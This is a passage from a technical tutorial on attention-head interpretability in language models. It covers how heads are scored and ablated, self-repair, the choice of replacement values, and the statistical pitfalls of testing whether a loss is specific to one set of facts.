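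Multiplying a head's logit contribution by its share of the residual stream doesn't clearly improve the ranking. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tried this in a classifier that detects malicious prompts. The combined score found more damaging heads for correctly flagged attacks, but the plain logit score did better for harmless prompts that were correctly passed. Removing the top six heads never lowered F1, an accuracy measure, by more than 0.015 from its starting value of about 0.91. Bouger and colleagues suspect the drop was small because of redundancy.

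### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the same head's output on a different prompt. Take "The Colosseum is in the country of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". The researcher runs both and saves every head's output, then measures two things for each head:

- necessity, the fall in ln p(Italy) on the Colosseum prompt when the head's output comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt;
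- sufficiency, the rise in ln p(Italy) on the Eiffel Tower prompt when the head's output comes from the Colosseum prompt.

Kadir and colleagues added the two numbers for the 50 heads that did the most damage in their one-at-a-time screen. This method requires one pass per head in each direction, plus the two original runs.

Measuring sufficiency can find redundant heads. If heads A and B both write Italy on the Colosseum prompt, transferring either one's output to the Eiffel Tower prompt raises the probability of Italy, so both score highly even though their necessity is zero. Sufficiency still misses a dormant backup head, because that head writes nothing on the Colosseum prompt for the researcher to transfer.

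The scores depend on the second prompt. A head that makes every country more likely as the answer has much the same effect on both prompts above, so it scores close to zero even if recall depends heavily on it. Finding it requires a second prompt that keeps the Colosseum but changes the relation. For tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted a head's average output from correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

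With thousands of heads, researchers often replace the individual passes with a gradient approximation called attribution patching. If o′_h is the head's output on the second prompt,

N(h) ≈ (o_h − o′_h) · ∂ ln p(answer)/∂o_h

Scoring every head then takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Setting o′_h to zero gives the signed version of the gradient score, which has the same weakness where the curve is flat.

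Researchers have also scored heads from their weights alone (MAPS) and by how closely their outputs match a vector for a concept (SAMD).

### Greedy selection

Once a researcher removes one head, the scores of the others are out of date, as *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) points out in its case for recalculating them at every step. Greedy selection does exactly that. It removes the most damaging head, scores all the remaining heads again with that one gone, and repeats. If Loss(S) is the fall in log-probability after removing the set S, the next head is the one that maximises

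Loss(S ∪ {h}) − Loss(S)

Choosing k heads from N one at a time, and rescoring the rest after each ablation, takes about N × k evaluations, each on the full set of prompts. A head that looked unimportant at first can score highly later because a head with the same function has been ablated.

But the search has to remove the partner first. In the toy case, greedy selection starts with C, after which removing either A or B adds nothing. If the search continues anyway and happens to take A, B scores 4.0 in the next round. Kadir and colleagues' version would have stopped, since it ends when a step adds less than 5% of the first head's effect. It also considered only the 30 best heads from the one-at-a-time ranking, which may leave out both A and B.

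Ablating the heads it found in the five models did as much damage as ablating the set chosen by patching, yet the two sets shared only three to five heads out of 20. Apparently, more than one set of heads can qualify as the most important.

### Sparse regression on random joint removals

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bair, Xu and colleagues remove many randomly chosen heads at once, then work out which removals caused the damage. The approach comes from compressed sensing, a set of techniques for reconstructing a mostly zero signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries.

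They start with a measurement matrix Φ, which has one row for each of M trials and one column for each of N heads. An entry Φ_ij is 1 if trial i removes head j and 0 if it leaves the head alone. Running the model on the task in every trial gives a list y of M accuracies. If x_j is the change in accuracy due to removing head j, then

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

where β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model and ε is noise. With 1,024 heads and 100 trials, infinitely many values of x fit the data. Bair and colleagues choose among them with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero:

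x̂ = argmin over x of (1/2M) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ Σ_j |x_j|

The first term favors a close fit, and the second favors using fewer heads. The researchers set λ to 0.01 and selected the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

The method assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads, k out of N, matter much for the task. Additivity means that the performance drop from removing several heads is about the sum of the drops from removing each alone. If both hold, theory suggests that the number of trials needs to grow only in proportion to k·log(N/k), whereas removing heads one at a time takes N trials.

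Bair and colleagues built the matrix in two ways. The first removed each head independently with a fixed probability, so some heads were removed more often than others by chance. The second, a stratified version, balanced the columns so that every head was removed about equally often, and it gave steadier results. For the grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, they used 100 trials on Llama-3.1-8B. Each trial removed 2% of the heads, or about 20, so each head was removed about twice in all.

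The additivity assumption rules out the toy case. When each trial removes 2% of the heads, A and B are both missing in about one trial in 2,500, so 100 trials will almost certainly not include one without both. Even with unlimited trials, the regression would attribute a loss of only 0.08 to each head, although removing both causes a loss of 4.0. ProxySPEX, a related method, estimates interactions between heads. When Bair and colleagues ran it for comparison, removing the five mathematics heads it found lowered accuracy by 41.9 points, against 41.1 for sparse regression with 300 trials and 34.1 with 100. But they limited ProxySPEX to 500 evaluations and three of the model's 32 layers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how common interactions are.

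### Mathematics, code, rhyming and swearing

The table compares methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Each number is the change in score, in percentage points, after zero ablation of five heads. For swearing, the score is the number of swear words the model produces when asked for some, scaled so that the intact model scores 100. Mean ablation gave similar losses on mathematics.

| | Intact model | Greedy | One at a time | Sparse regression | Same, mean of three runs | Five random heads |
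|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.5 | −55.4 | −47.9 | −48.4 | −40.6 | −6.0 |
| Code (MBPP) | 58.4 | −20.0 | −17.0 | −16.0 | −11.7 | −1.2 |
| Swearing | 100 | −87.5 | −59.9 | −85.4 | −80.0 | not reported |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | −59.3 | −43.4 | −34.5 | −18.3 | not reported |
| Evaluations | | 5,120 | 1,024 | 100 to 200 | 100 to 200 | |

On mathematics, sparse regression needs about a fiftieth as many evaluations as greedy selection and does nearly as well in the single run that Bair and colleagues chose for the comparison. Averaged over three runs, it does worse than one-at-a-time removal on everything except swearing. The evaluation counts also leave out the search for good settings, which Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 trials at each of three removal rates. Running all nine combinations separately would take 1,800 evaluations, more than the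 1,024 needed to remove each head once.

The heads appear to matter for mathematics in general, since removing those found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on a separate set of plain arithmetic problems by 60.2 points. Most of the effect on GSM8K came from two heads, head 21 of layer 16 and head 13 of layer 15, which earlier research had linked to the first and second numbers in a sum. The rest of the list is much less stable. With 100 trials, the method recovered on average only a third of the top five heads identified by removing heads one at a time.

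Removing the five mathematics heads lowered scores on four general benchmarks, which cover everyday reasoning, reading, science and academic knowledge, by an average of 1.0 point. Removing five random heads lowered them by about 1.1 points. The pattern held across six Llama and Qwen models with 512 to 1,920 heads. Losses ranged from 22.8 to 60.5 points on mathematics, 6.9 to 49.0 on code, 21.8 to 80.0 on swearing and 17.4 to 32.7 on rhyming, while the general benchmarks never fell by more than 3.7.

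The evidence is weaker for rhyming and swearing. Bair and colleagues ran the random-head control in only one model, and not on these two tasks. They had just 12 swearing prompts and had also used six of them to find the heads.

These results don't show that facts depend on a few heads. Bair and colleagues define a capability as behaviour that doesn't rest solely on factual knowledge or memorisation. Their closest test of factual knowledge was a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The method mostly failed on this test in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing five heads lowered scores by between 0.5 and 3.2 points. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, removing one head brought scores in all three subjects close to random guessing, but it did the same to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge. Bair and colleagues think this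 head may handle the format of the questions rather than their content.

### Universal heads

In all the Llama models and two of the Qwen models, the method also turned up heads whose loss harms many tasks at once. Bair and colleagues call them universal heads. They sit in the first two layers. Without head 29 of layer 1, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on the two mathematics tests fell from about 82% to below 1%, and its code scores fell to zero. On MMLU it dropped from 68.0% to 23.2%, slightly worse than guessing. (Rhyming and swearing hardly changed, so "universal" is a little too strong.)

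These failures don't look like forgetting. On mathematics problems, the model often repeated one sentence over and over. When asked for various programs, it kept writing a function that checks whether a number is prime. On multiple-choice questions, it gave every option an extremely low probability. One of the other universal heads attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it helps keep attention stable rather than perform any particular task.

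A ranking based on target facts alone can easily put such a head first. If removing the head makes the model give every possible answer a tiny probability, the log-probability of Paris falls sharply, and the head gets a huge importance score for French landmarks. It would get an equally large score for tennis players. In 2019, Michel and colleagues similarly found that the heads that mattered most on one dataset tended to matter most on another from a different domain. A high importance score therefore shows that a model relies on a head for the target facts, but not what else the model relies on it for.

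Bair and colleagues removed the universal heads from their lists before measuring specificity. They stress that their method doesn't search for heads that affect only one task. That is true of the regression, but the filtering afterwards partly selects for such heads.

### Selectivity filters

The remedy is to score every head on unrelated facts too. Kadir and colleagues did this with three kinds of control prompt. One kept the network record but asked for the website's category, another kept it but asked what "IP" stands for, and the last had no record and asked for a sum. Each head's selectivity was its importance for the target task minus its average importance for the controls:

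Sel(h) = I_target(h) − ⅓ [I_category(h) + I_vocabulary(h) + I_sum(h)]

The researchers kept only heads with positive selectivity and ranked them by patching score. In an experiment on landmarks, the controls would be the discovery parts of the unrelated sets, such as those on company headquarters and athletes' sports.

A head can have positive selectivity and still affect unrelated facts. For example, ablating a universal head might lower the log-probability of the target facts by 8.0 and of the unrelated ones by 7.0. Selectivity is also positive for a head whose ablation lowers the log-probability by 0.5 on the target facts, 0.9 on one control set and nothing on the other two, because the average loss across the controls is only 0.3. A researcher can guard against both cases by also setting a limit on the loss for each unrelated set.

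The filter can only remove heads that respond to something the controls cover. Kadir and colleagues trained a classifier on the outputs of the 20 heads they kept, to recognise when a model was retrieving network information. In all five models, the classifier also responded to every question that asked for an address when the prompt contained no record, so it was reacting to the wording. Discarding heads that responded to network vocabulary fixed this in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models.

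A blunter alternative is to leave out of the top k any head that also ranks near the top for unrelated facts. Yin and Steinhardt used a similar exclusion to test which of two kinds of head lets a model learn a task from examples: induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, or function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores, but heads that scored well on one tended to score fairly well on the other. Removing the top induction heads hurt performance. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, the damage in models with more than a billion parameters was no worse than from removing random heads.

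Held-out facts are essential with all these filters, because selecting heads for specificity guarantees some specificity on the facts used to select them. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and each matters equally for landmarks and sports. With a limited number of facts, the measured difference between the two will still vary from head to head by chance, say with a standard deviation of 0.05 in log-probability. The ten largest differences will average about 0.13. If the heads' effects add up, removing all ten will produce a contrast of about 1.3 on those facts, even though none of the heads is specific to either topic. On new facts the contrast should be close to zero.

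Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others. The related facts should stay out of the filter, because penalising heads for damaging them will make the contrast too small, and rewarding heads for damaging them will make it too large.

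## Removing the selected heads

Before removing the top-k heads, a researcher has to decide where in the computation to intervene, what to replace each head's output with, and how much the rest of the model is allowed to change in response. These choices affect how much knowledge the model loses and how semantically specific the loss looks.

### Where to zero a head

In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers per token. The model joins these into one vector of 768 numbers, with head h (counting from 0) at positions 64h to 64h + 63, and multiplies the vector by the output projection. To remove head 7, the researcher sets positions 448 to 511 of the vector to zero before this multiplication.

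The projection's output also has 768 numbers, so the same line of code runs without an error if it is applied after the projection instead of before it. Each of those numbers is a sum over all 12 heads, so zeroing numbers 448 to 511 deletes part of every head's contribution and leaves head 7's contribution to the other 704 numbers in place.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports that this mistake gave head scores almost unrelated to the correct ones. Its author, Juli Huang, found the faulty version while checking existing code. The two methods' scores for a head differed by 0.067 in log-probability on average, more than twice the average drop from removing a random head (0.029). The two sets of scores were also almost uncorrelated in a second model, DistilGPT2.

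The correct procedure looks like this:

```
before the output projection of layer L runs on its input x:
    # x has shape: prompts × positions × (heads · d)
    x = copy(x)
    for h in heads_to_ablate[L]:
        x[:, :, h·d : (h+1)·d] = replacement[L][h]
    run the projection on x
```

Here d is the size of one head's output. For zero ablation, the replacement is a vector of zeros. Programmers call a function that intervenes this way a hook.

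Huang's tests confirm that the hook zeroes only the requested slice and that removing it restores the original output exactly. They also confirm that the faulty hook changes the logits without changing the projection's input, so a change in the logits doesn't show that a hook is in the right place. Two more checks are easy to add. Replacing a head's output with its own saved value should leave every logit unchanged, and zeroing all the heads in a layer should reduce the attention layer's output to the projection's bias, or to zero in models without one.

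Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads (four in Llama-3.1-8B) share the same keys and values and differ only in their queries. Each head still has its own slice of the projection's input, so the code above works unchanged, whereas zeroing the shared values would remove every head in the group. Bair and colleagues sometimes found several of a task's top heads in the same group, and suggest that these heads draw on the same information. (Heads 29 and 31 of layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, both universal heads, also share a group.) Five top heads may therefore draw on fewer than five separate sources of information, so five random heads scattered over the model are not quite a fair comparison.

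### What to put in its place

Researchers have used at least six replacements. In the table, o_h(x) is the head's output on prompt x, D is a reference set of prompts, and M(x) is the model's prediction.

| Ablation | o_h(x) becomes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean | average of o_h(x′) over D | How much depends on what is particular to this prompt in the head's output? |
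| Resample | o_h(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D | What happens if the head's output comes from unrelated text? |
| Counterfactual | o_h(π(x)), where π(x) is x with one feature changed | How much does that feature matter through this head? |
| Optimal | a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(x; o_h = a), M(x))] | How well could the model do with no information about the prompt from this head? |
| Scaled | α·o_h(x) + (1 − α)·r, where r is any replacement above | How does the loss grow as the head's contribution fades? |

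Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing a head's output. Deletion removes information that the head supplied about the prompt. Spoofing adds information that is wrong, or that conflicts with the rest of the residual stream in a way the model never encountered in training. Only the harm from deletion shows what the head was contributing. For example, replacing a head's output on the Colosseum prompt with its output on the Eiffel Tower prompt removes information about Italy but also adds information about France.

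Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing by replacing the head's output with the constant a* that gives the lowest expected loss. The loss L is the distance between the ablated and the original predictions, and g(a) is its expected value when the head always outputs a. A replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt is either one constant or a random choice among several, so its expected loss is an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Any additional loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

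The method used to remove a head can add a large loss of its own. Li and Janson ablated single heads and feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is John. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The method also changed how the components ranked by importance. Counterfactual ablation, which swaps only the names, is arguably the best older standard for this task. The rank correlation with it was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

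Optimal ablation has a drawback for testing specificity, because the constant can contain information about the set of facts as a whole. If every target answer is Paris, the best constant will probably make "Paris" more likely on every prompt, which hides part of the loss. Fitting one constant per head on the discovery parts of all the sets together reduces this problem. Optimal ablation also takes a lot of compute. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, and a researcher would have to repeat this for every set of heads, including every random draw.

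The effect of mean ablation also depends on the reference set. A relation head's average output over prompts about countries still raises the scores of all countries, so replacing the head's output with this average changes little. The average over general text mostly lacks that effect. Ablation with the country average therefore tests whether the head helps to choose between countries, while ablation with the general-text average also tests whether it helps to produce a country at all.

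The worst choice is an average over the target facts alone. On a prompt about an athlete's sport, the ablated head would then push towards country names, which it may never have done before ablation. Damage to the unrelated facts would rise and the contrast with the target facts would shrink, although the heads had contributed nothing to the unrelated facts. A researcher can avoid this by using the same average for every set of facts, taken over text that covers all of them.

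Resampling has the advantage of inserting an output that the head actually produces on some prompt, though the rest of the model may never have received that output in this context. The results are noisy because one random prompt may share the right answer and the next may lead to a different one, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), "mean ablation" means giving a head uniform attention, so that its output is the plain average of its value vectors at all the tokens so far. On a ten-token prompt, each token still contributes a tenth of that average, including the tokens of the subject. This tests whether it matters where the head attends, but despite the name, it doesn't stop the head from using information from the prompt.

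Scaled ablation shows how the loss changes as α falls from 1 to 0, which a single replacement can't show. If the loss rises steadily, the head's contribution probably adds to those of other heads. If the loss doesn't change until α is close to 0, even a small part of the contribution is enough.

The choice of replacement may matter less for the heads with the largest effects. When Bair and colleagues removed the top five mathematics heads from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. The losses were 60.2 and 55.4 points on plain arithmetic, and 1.0 point with either method on the general benchmarks. The differences between methods are no larger than the variation between runs, so most of this loss can't be an artefact of the zeros. But the comparison covers only one skill in one model and excludes the universal heads, whose removal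 produced the oddest behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation for their main results to avoid the unnatural inputs that zeros create, and report that their findings held under other ablations.

### Positions, attention patterns and paths

A head produces an output at every token, so researchers have to choose the tokens at which to replace it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention only at the last token of each prompt, while Bair and colleagues set a head's whole output to zero. Ablation at the last token tests whether a head helps to extract the answer or bring in the relation at that token. Ablation at all tokens also removes what the head did at earlier tokens, such as helping to combine "Brandenburg" and "Gate" into one subject.

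The first option misses heads that act at the subject. The second can distort the contrast if the related subjects have longer names than the unrelated ones, because longer names give the ablation more to disrupt. If the answer has several tokens, the researcher also has to keep the heads ablated while the model produces each one.

Ablating a head changes the input to later heads, which may then attend to different tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe pattern-preserving ablation, which prevents this. They run the model once intact and record every attention weight, then run it again with the head ablated and the recorded weights in place. Later heads then attend to the same tokens as before, and only the values they collect may change, whereas full ablation lets the attention weights change too.

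Aoyama and Wilcox got similar results with the two methods. But their models had at most 410 million parameters, and they measured how well the models' predictions matched human reading times. The difference could be larger in a test of factual recall, because only full ablation lets a later head compensate by attending more strongly to the subject.

A still stricter intervention holds everything else in the model fixed. McGrath and colleagues set out the difference in terms from the study of causation. Let z(x) be the logit of the answer and r the replacement:

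total effect = z(x; o_h = r) − z(x)

direct effect = z(x; o_h = r, all other components as in the intact run) − z(x)

When r is zero, the direct effect is the head's direct logit attribution with its sign reversed. The total effect also includes changes in later layers, which can add to the damage or repair it. Testing whether the model can still recall where landmarks are requires measuring the total effect, while the direct effect shows what a head itself writes into the residual stream. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, ablating early attention layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

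### Damage from the replacement itself

Later layers are trained with each head's normal output, so they can come to depend on a vector that a head adds almost unchanged on every prompt. Zero ablation removes that vector and may damage recall of every fact, even if the head carried no information about any of them. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the output. If a loss on unrelated facts disappears when the researcher switches from zero to mean ablation, the loss probably came from removing that constant part.

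One source of distortion can be written out exactly. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size, a step called LayerNorm (many recent models use a close variant, RMSNorm). Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks it less and every other contribution gets larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the effect for a head with no later layers to influence:

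Δz = (S/S′ − 1)·z + (S/S′)·ΔD

Here z is the answer's original logit, ΔD is the change in the head's direct contribution, and S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. If the divisor stayed the same, the logit would fall by 0.50. Because the divisor changes, the logit falls by only 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21, so a 2% change in scale masks more than half of the head's contribution.

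Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. It was above 1 on 90.7% of those tokens with resampling, 98.8% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the right answer even though the head had been supporting it. They recommend either holding the divisor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

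The change in scale affects facts unequally. Multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 raises an answer's probability if its logit is above the probability-weighted average of all logits, and lowers it otherwise. A fact the model barely recalls may therefore lose log-probability from the rescaling alone, while a fact it recalls well gains some. If the related facts have a lower baseline than the unrelated ones, this adds to the contrast between them.

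The size of the disturbance also differs between the two sets. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention, and under zero or mean ablation the dose depends on the prompt. A head selected for landmarks will often produce its largest outputs on prompts about landmarks, so setting it to zero disturbs the residual stream most on those prompts. Some of the additional loss on related facts may come from this larger disturbance, which would make the loss look more specific than it is. The random-head control won't correct for this if the random heads have small outputs. Severe damage makes the loss look less specific, because the two sets can't differ much once the model assigns almost no probability to any correct answer.

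### Self-repair

Self-repair makes a head look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, with 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at the last token with each of 15 alternatives taken from other prompts. They then compared each later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

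In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after an earlier attention layer was removed. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the top answer's score, lowered it less. For ablations of middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the later layers' response. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. Researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

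These experiments removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and measured

self-repair = Δz − ΔD

If a head contributed 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In experiments on several families of models, self-repair occurred in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct contributions, the size of the contribution on a token hardly predicted the effect of removing the head. An average over a handful of prompts can therefore be misleading.

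They traced part of the repair to LayerNorm, which made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. Another part came from a small number of neurons in late feed-forward layers. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, where each feed-forward layer has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

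It is debatable whether this counts as repair, since no component takes over the head's job. A component that opposed the head now has less to oppose. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* raises this question about self-repair in general. It also points out that the usual measurements, which read a component's effect directly from the logits, are less accurate for components further from the output. That could be why every compensating component found so far is in a late layer.

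Newer experiments suggest that both processes occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more are removed, backup heads contribute more to the answer, while copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a token that the model is already about to predict, have less effect. By the tenth removal their suppression has almost vanished, so this second source of apparent repair can run out. If factual recall behaves similarly, removing the first few heads may seem nearly harmless and removing the next few may do much more damage, so the contrast could depend heavily on k.

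A narrower intervention in the same experiments removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads then contributed the same amount as before or slightly less. The absence of that direct input alone therefore doesn't explain why they compensate under full ablation.

Backup heads that do nothing in the intact model are a problem for the ranking as well, as the case of heads A and B showed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to find them. It removes a known set of heads S and ranks the others by how much their own effect has grown:

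growth(h) = [Loss(S ∪ {h}) − Loss(S)] − Loss({h})

In the earlier example, A and B could each supply the answer and C made a small separate contribution. With A removed, B's growth is 4.0 − 0 = 4.0 and C's is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Greedy selection uses only the part in square brackets, so it would give C a score of 0.3. Subtracting the effect of removing a head alone also lowers the scores of universal heads, whose removal does much the same damage whether or not other heads are missing. On GPT-2 small's name-completion task, the method recovered the backup heads that earlier researchers had documented, and the paper extends it to eight models from six other families. But the method needs a good starting set S, and in the example it would find nothing if the researcher began with C.

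What self-repair does to the specificity contrast depends on where it happens. Suppose the selected heads directly contribute 3.0 to the answer's logit on related facts and 1.0 on unrelated facts, and leave the random-head control aside:

| Repaired on related facts | Repaired on unrelated facts | Fall on related facts | Fall on unrelated facts | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
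| 70% | 70% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| 0% | 70% | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

Equal repair shrinks the contrast but keeps its sign. Repair concentrated on the related facts can eliminate the contrast, and repair concentrated on the unrelated facts exaggerates it. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its removal, so the lost contrast in the third row is a real possibility for heads chosen because they matter for the target facts. Reporting the direct effect next to the total effect would reveal this, since the direct contrast would still be 2.0. That would be evidence that the heads' direct output contributes more to the related facts, even though the model can recall those facts about as well as the others without these heads.

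## Testing whether the loss is specific

The specificity contrast combines four losses: those on the related and the unrelated facts, first without the selected heads and then without random heads.

### A difference of differences

Let R be the held-out related facts and U the held-out unrelated facts. L_sel is the average fall in the model's score without the selected heads, and L_rand is the average fall without equally many random heads. Then

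C = [L_sel(R) − L_rand(R)] − [L_sel(U) − L_rand(U)]

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Average probability of the right answer | Related facts | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the selected heads | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Without random heads | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Removing the selected heads causes a loss of 0.60 on the related facts, and removing random heads causes a loss of 0.02, so the corrected loss is 0.58. On the unrelated facts, the two losses are 0.05 and 0.03, so the corrected loss is 0.02. The contrast is 0.58 − 0.02 = 0.56.

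Without the correction, random damage can look specific. When Bair and colleagues ablated five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B, its score fell 6.0 points on GSM8K but only 0.2 on MMLU.

### How the scale can create a contrast

Suppose an ablation damages every fact equally, in the sense that it subtracts 2 from the log-odds of every right answer. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). In a language model they have a simple relation to the logits:

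ln(p / (1 − p)) = z_answer − ln Σ_(v ≠ answer) exp(z_v)

If the ablation lowers the answer's logit by 2 and leaves all the others alone, the answer's log-odds fall by exactly 2, whatever its starting probability. But a probability that starts at 0.60 drops to 0.17, while one that starts at 0.99 drops only to 0.93. If the related facts start at 0.60 and the unrelated ones at 0.99, an equal loss in log-odds will look highly specific to the related facts when it is measured in probability.

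The table shows that switching to log-probability doesn't help. The table leaves out the random-head control and adds a second case, in which the value for the related facts falls only to 0.30.

| Scale | Contrast if related facts fall from 0.60 to 0.17 and unrelated from 0.99 to 0.93 | Contrast if related facts fall from 0.60 to 0.30 and unrelated from 0.99 to 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.24 |
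| Log-probability | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| Log-odds | 0 | −0.76 |

In the second case the sign changes. On the log-odds scale, the ablation harms the *unrelated* facts more.

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which the probability of a correct answer falls faster over time in one condition than in another. He drew four possible curves relating that probability to the quality of the information in memory. The same results would mean that people forget faster in that condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and more slowly in that condition under the fourth.

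If we know only that the curve always rises, we can trust a difference of differences only when it crosses over, meaning that the order of the conditions reverses. The same limit applies to an S-shaped curve, like the one that turns log-odds into probabilities.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example, which they credit to Loftus. On a 100-kilometre trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h. Wagenmakers and colleagues also checked a year of articles in the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 significant differences of this kind between pairs of conditions, of which only four clearly crossed over.

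Loftus points out that the problem goes away when the exact curve is known, because one can then convert the data and analyse the quantity of interest directly. Language model researchers have one advantage over psychologists here, because they know the softmax exactly and can work with log-odds or with the gap between the logits of the right answer and the main alternative. But nobody knows how either measure relates to how much the model "knows", so the choice of scale is still partly a judgement.

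The safest remedy is to give the two sets of facts the same baseline. In the first example both started at 0.90, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 is larger than a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 on any scale that keeps the order of the probabilities. The contrast is positive on all three scales, at 0.56 in probability, 1.05 in log-probability and 2.67 in log-odds.

### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy hides even more, because it counts an answer as right whenever it has the highest probability, even by a small margin. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang tested GPT-2 small on sequences of four words followed by the first three again, where the right answer is the fourth word. Accuracy was 99.5%, but the average log-probability of the right answer was −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of 44%. An ablation could halve that probability without changing the accuracy,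 as long as no other word became more likely than the right one.

Huang's comparison task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20. GPT-2 small got every sum wrong, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, and by that measure arithmetic would always seem to survive intact. The same thing happens when unrelated facts include ones that the model never knew. On multiple-choice questions the floor is the score for guessing, usually 25%. Log-probability still has room to fall in all these cases. (The average for the sums was −7.44.)

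Researchers often keep only the facts that the intact model gets right, but this can make the problem worse. Both sets then start at 100% accuracy and look perfectly matched, even though the right answer may lead its rivals by 1 logit in the related set and by 8 in the unrelated set. In that case, a small amount of general damage will lower accuracy only on the related facts. Researchers should therefore match the sets on the size of the lead. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, give psychologists the same general warning about yes-or-no outcomes and scales with upper and lower limits.

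### Why one random draw is not enough

The loss from ablating random heads varies a lot depending on which heads are drawn. On GSM8K, Bair and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.8 points for this loss, about as large as its average. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) at first used a single random set for each model, with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. In Pythia 1B, that set moved the outcome measure from 4% to 36%. Eight further random sets gave an average of 8% and a maximum of 28%, so the first set was more extreme than all of them. In OLMo 1B, the first set was typical.

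Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ran a larger test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. They ranked heads using 12 different measures of how much each head attended to the relevant part of an image, and took the top 100 from each ranking. In one experiment, they forced the selected heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four and measured how far this steered the model's answer. Scores for single random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with only one random set could have supported almost any conclusion. None of the 12 selected sets scored significantly higher than random sets from the same layers.

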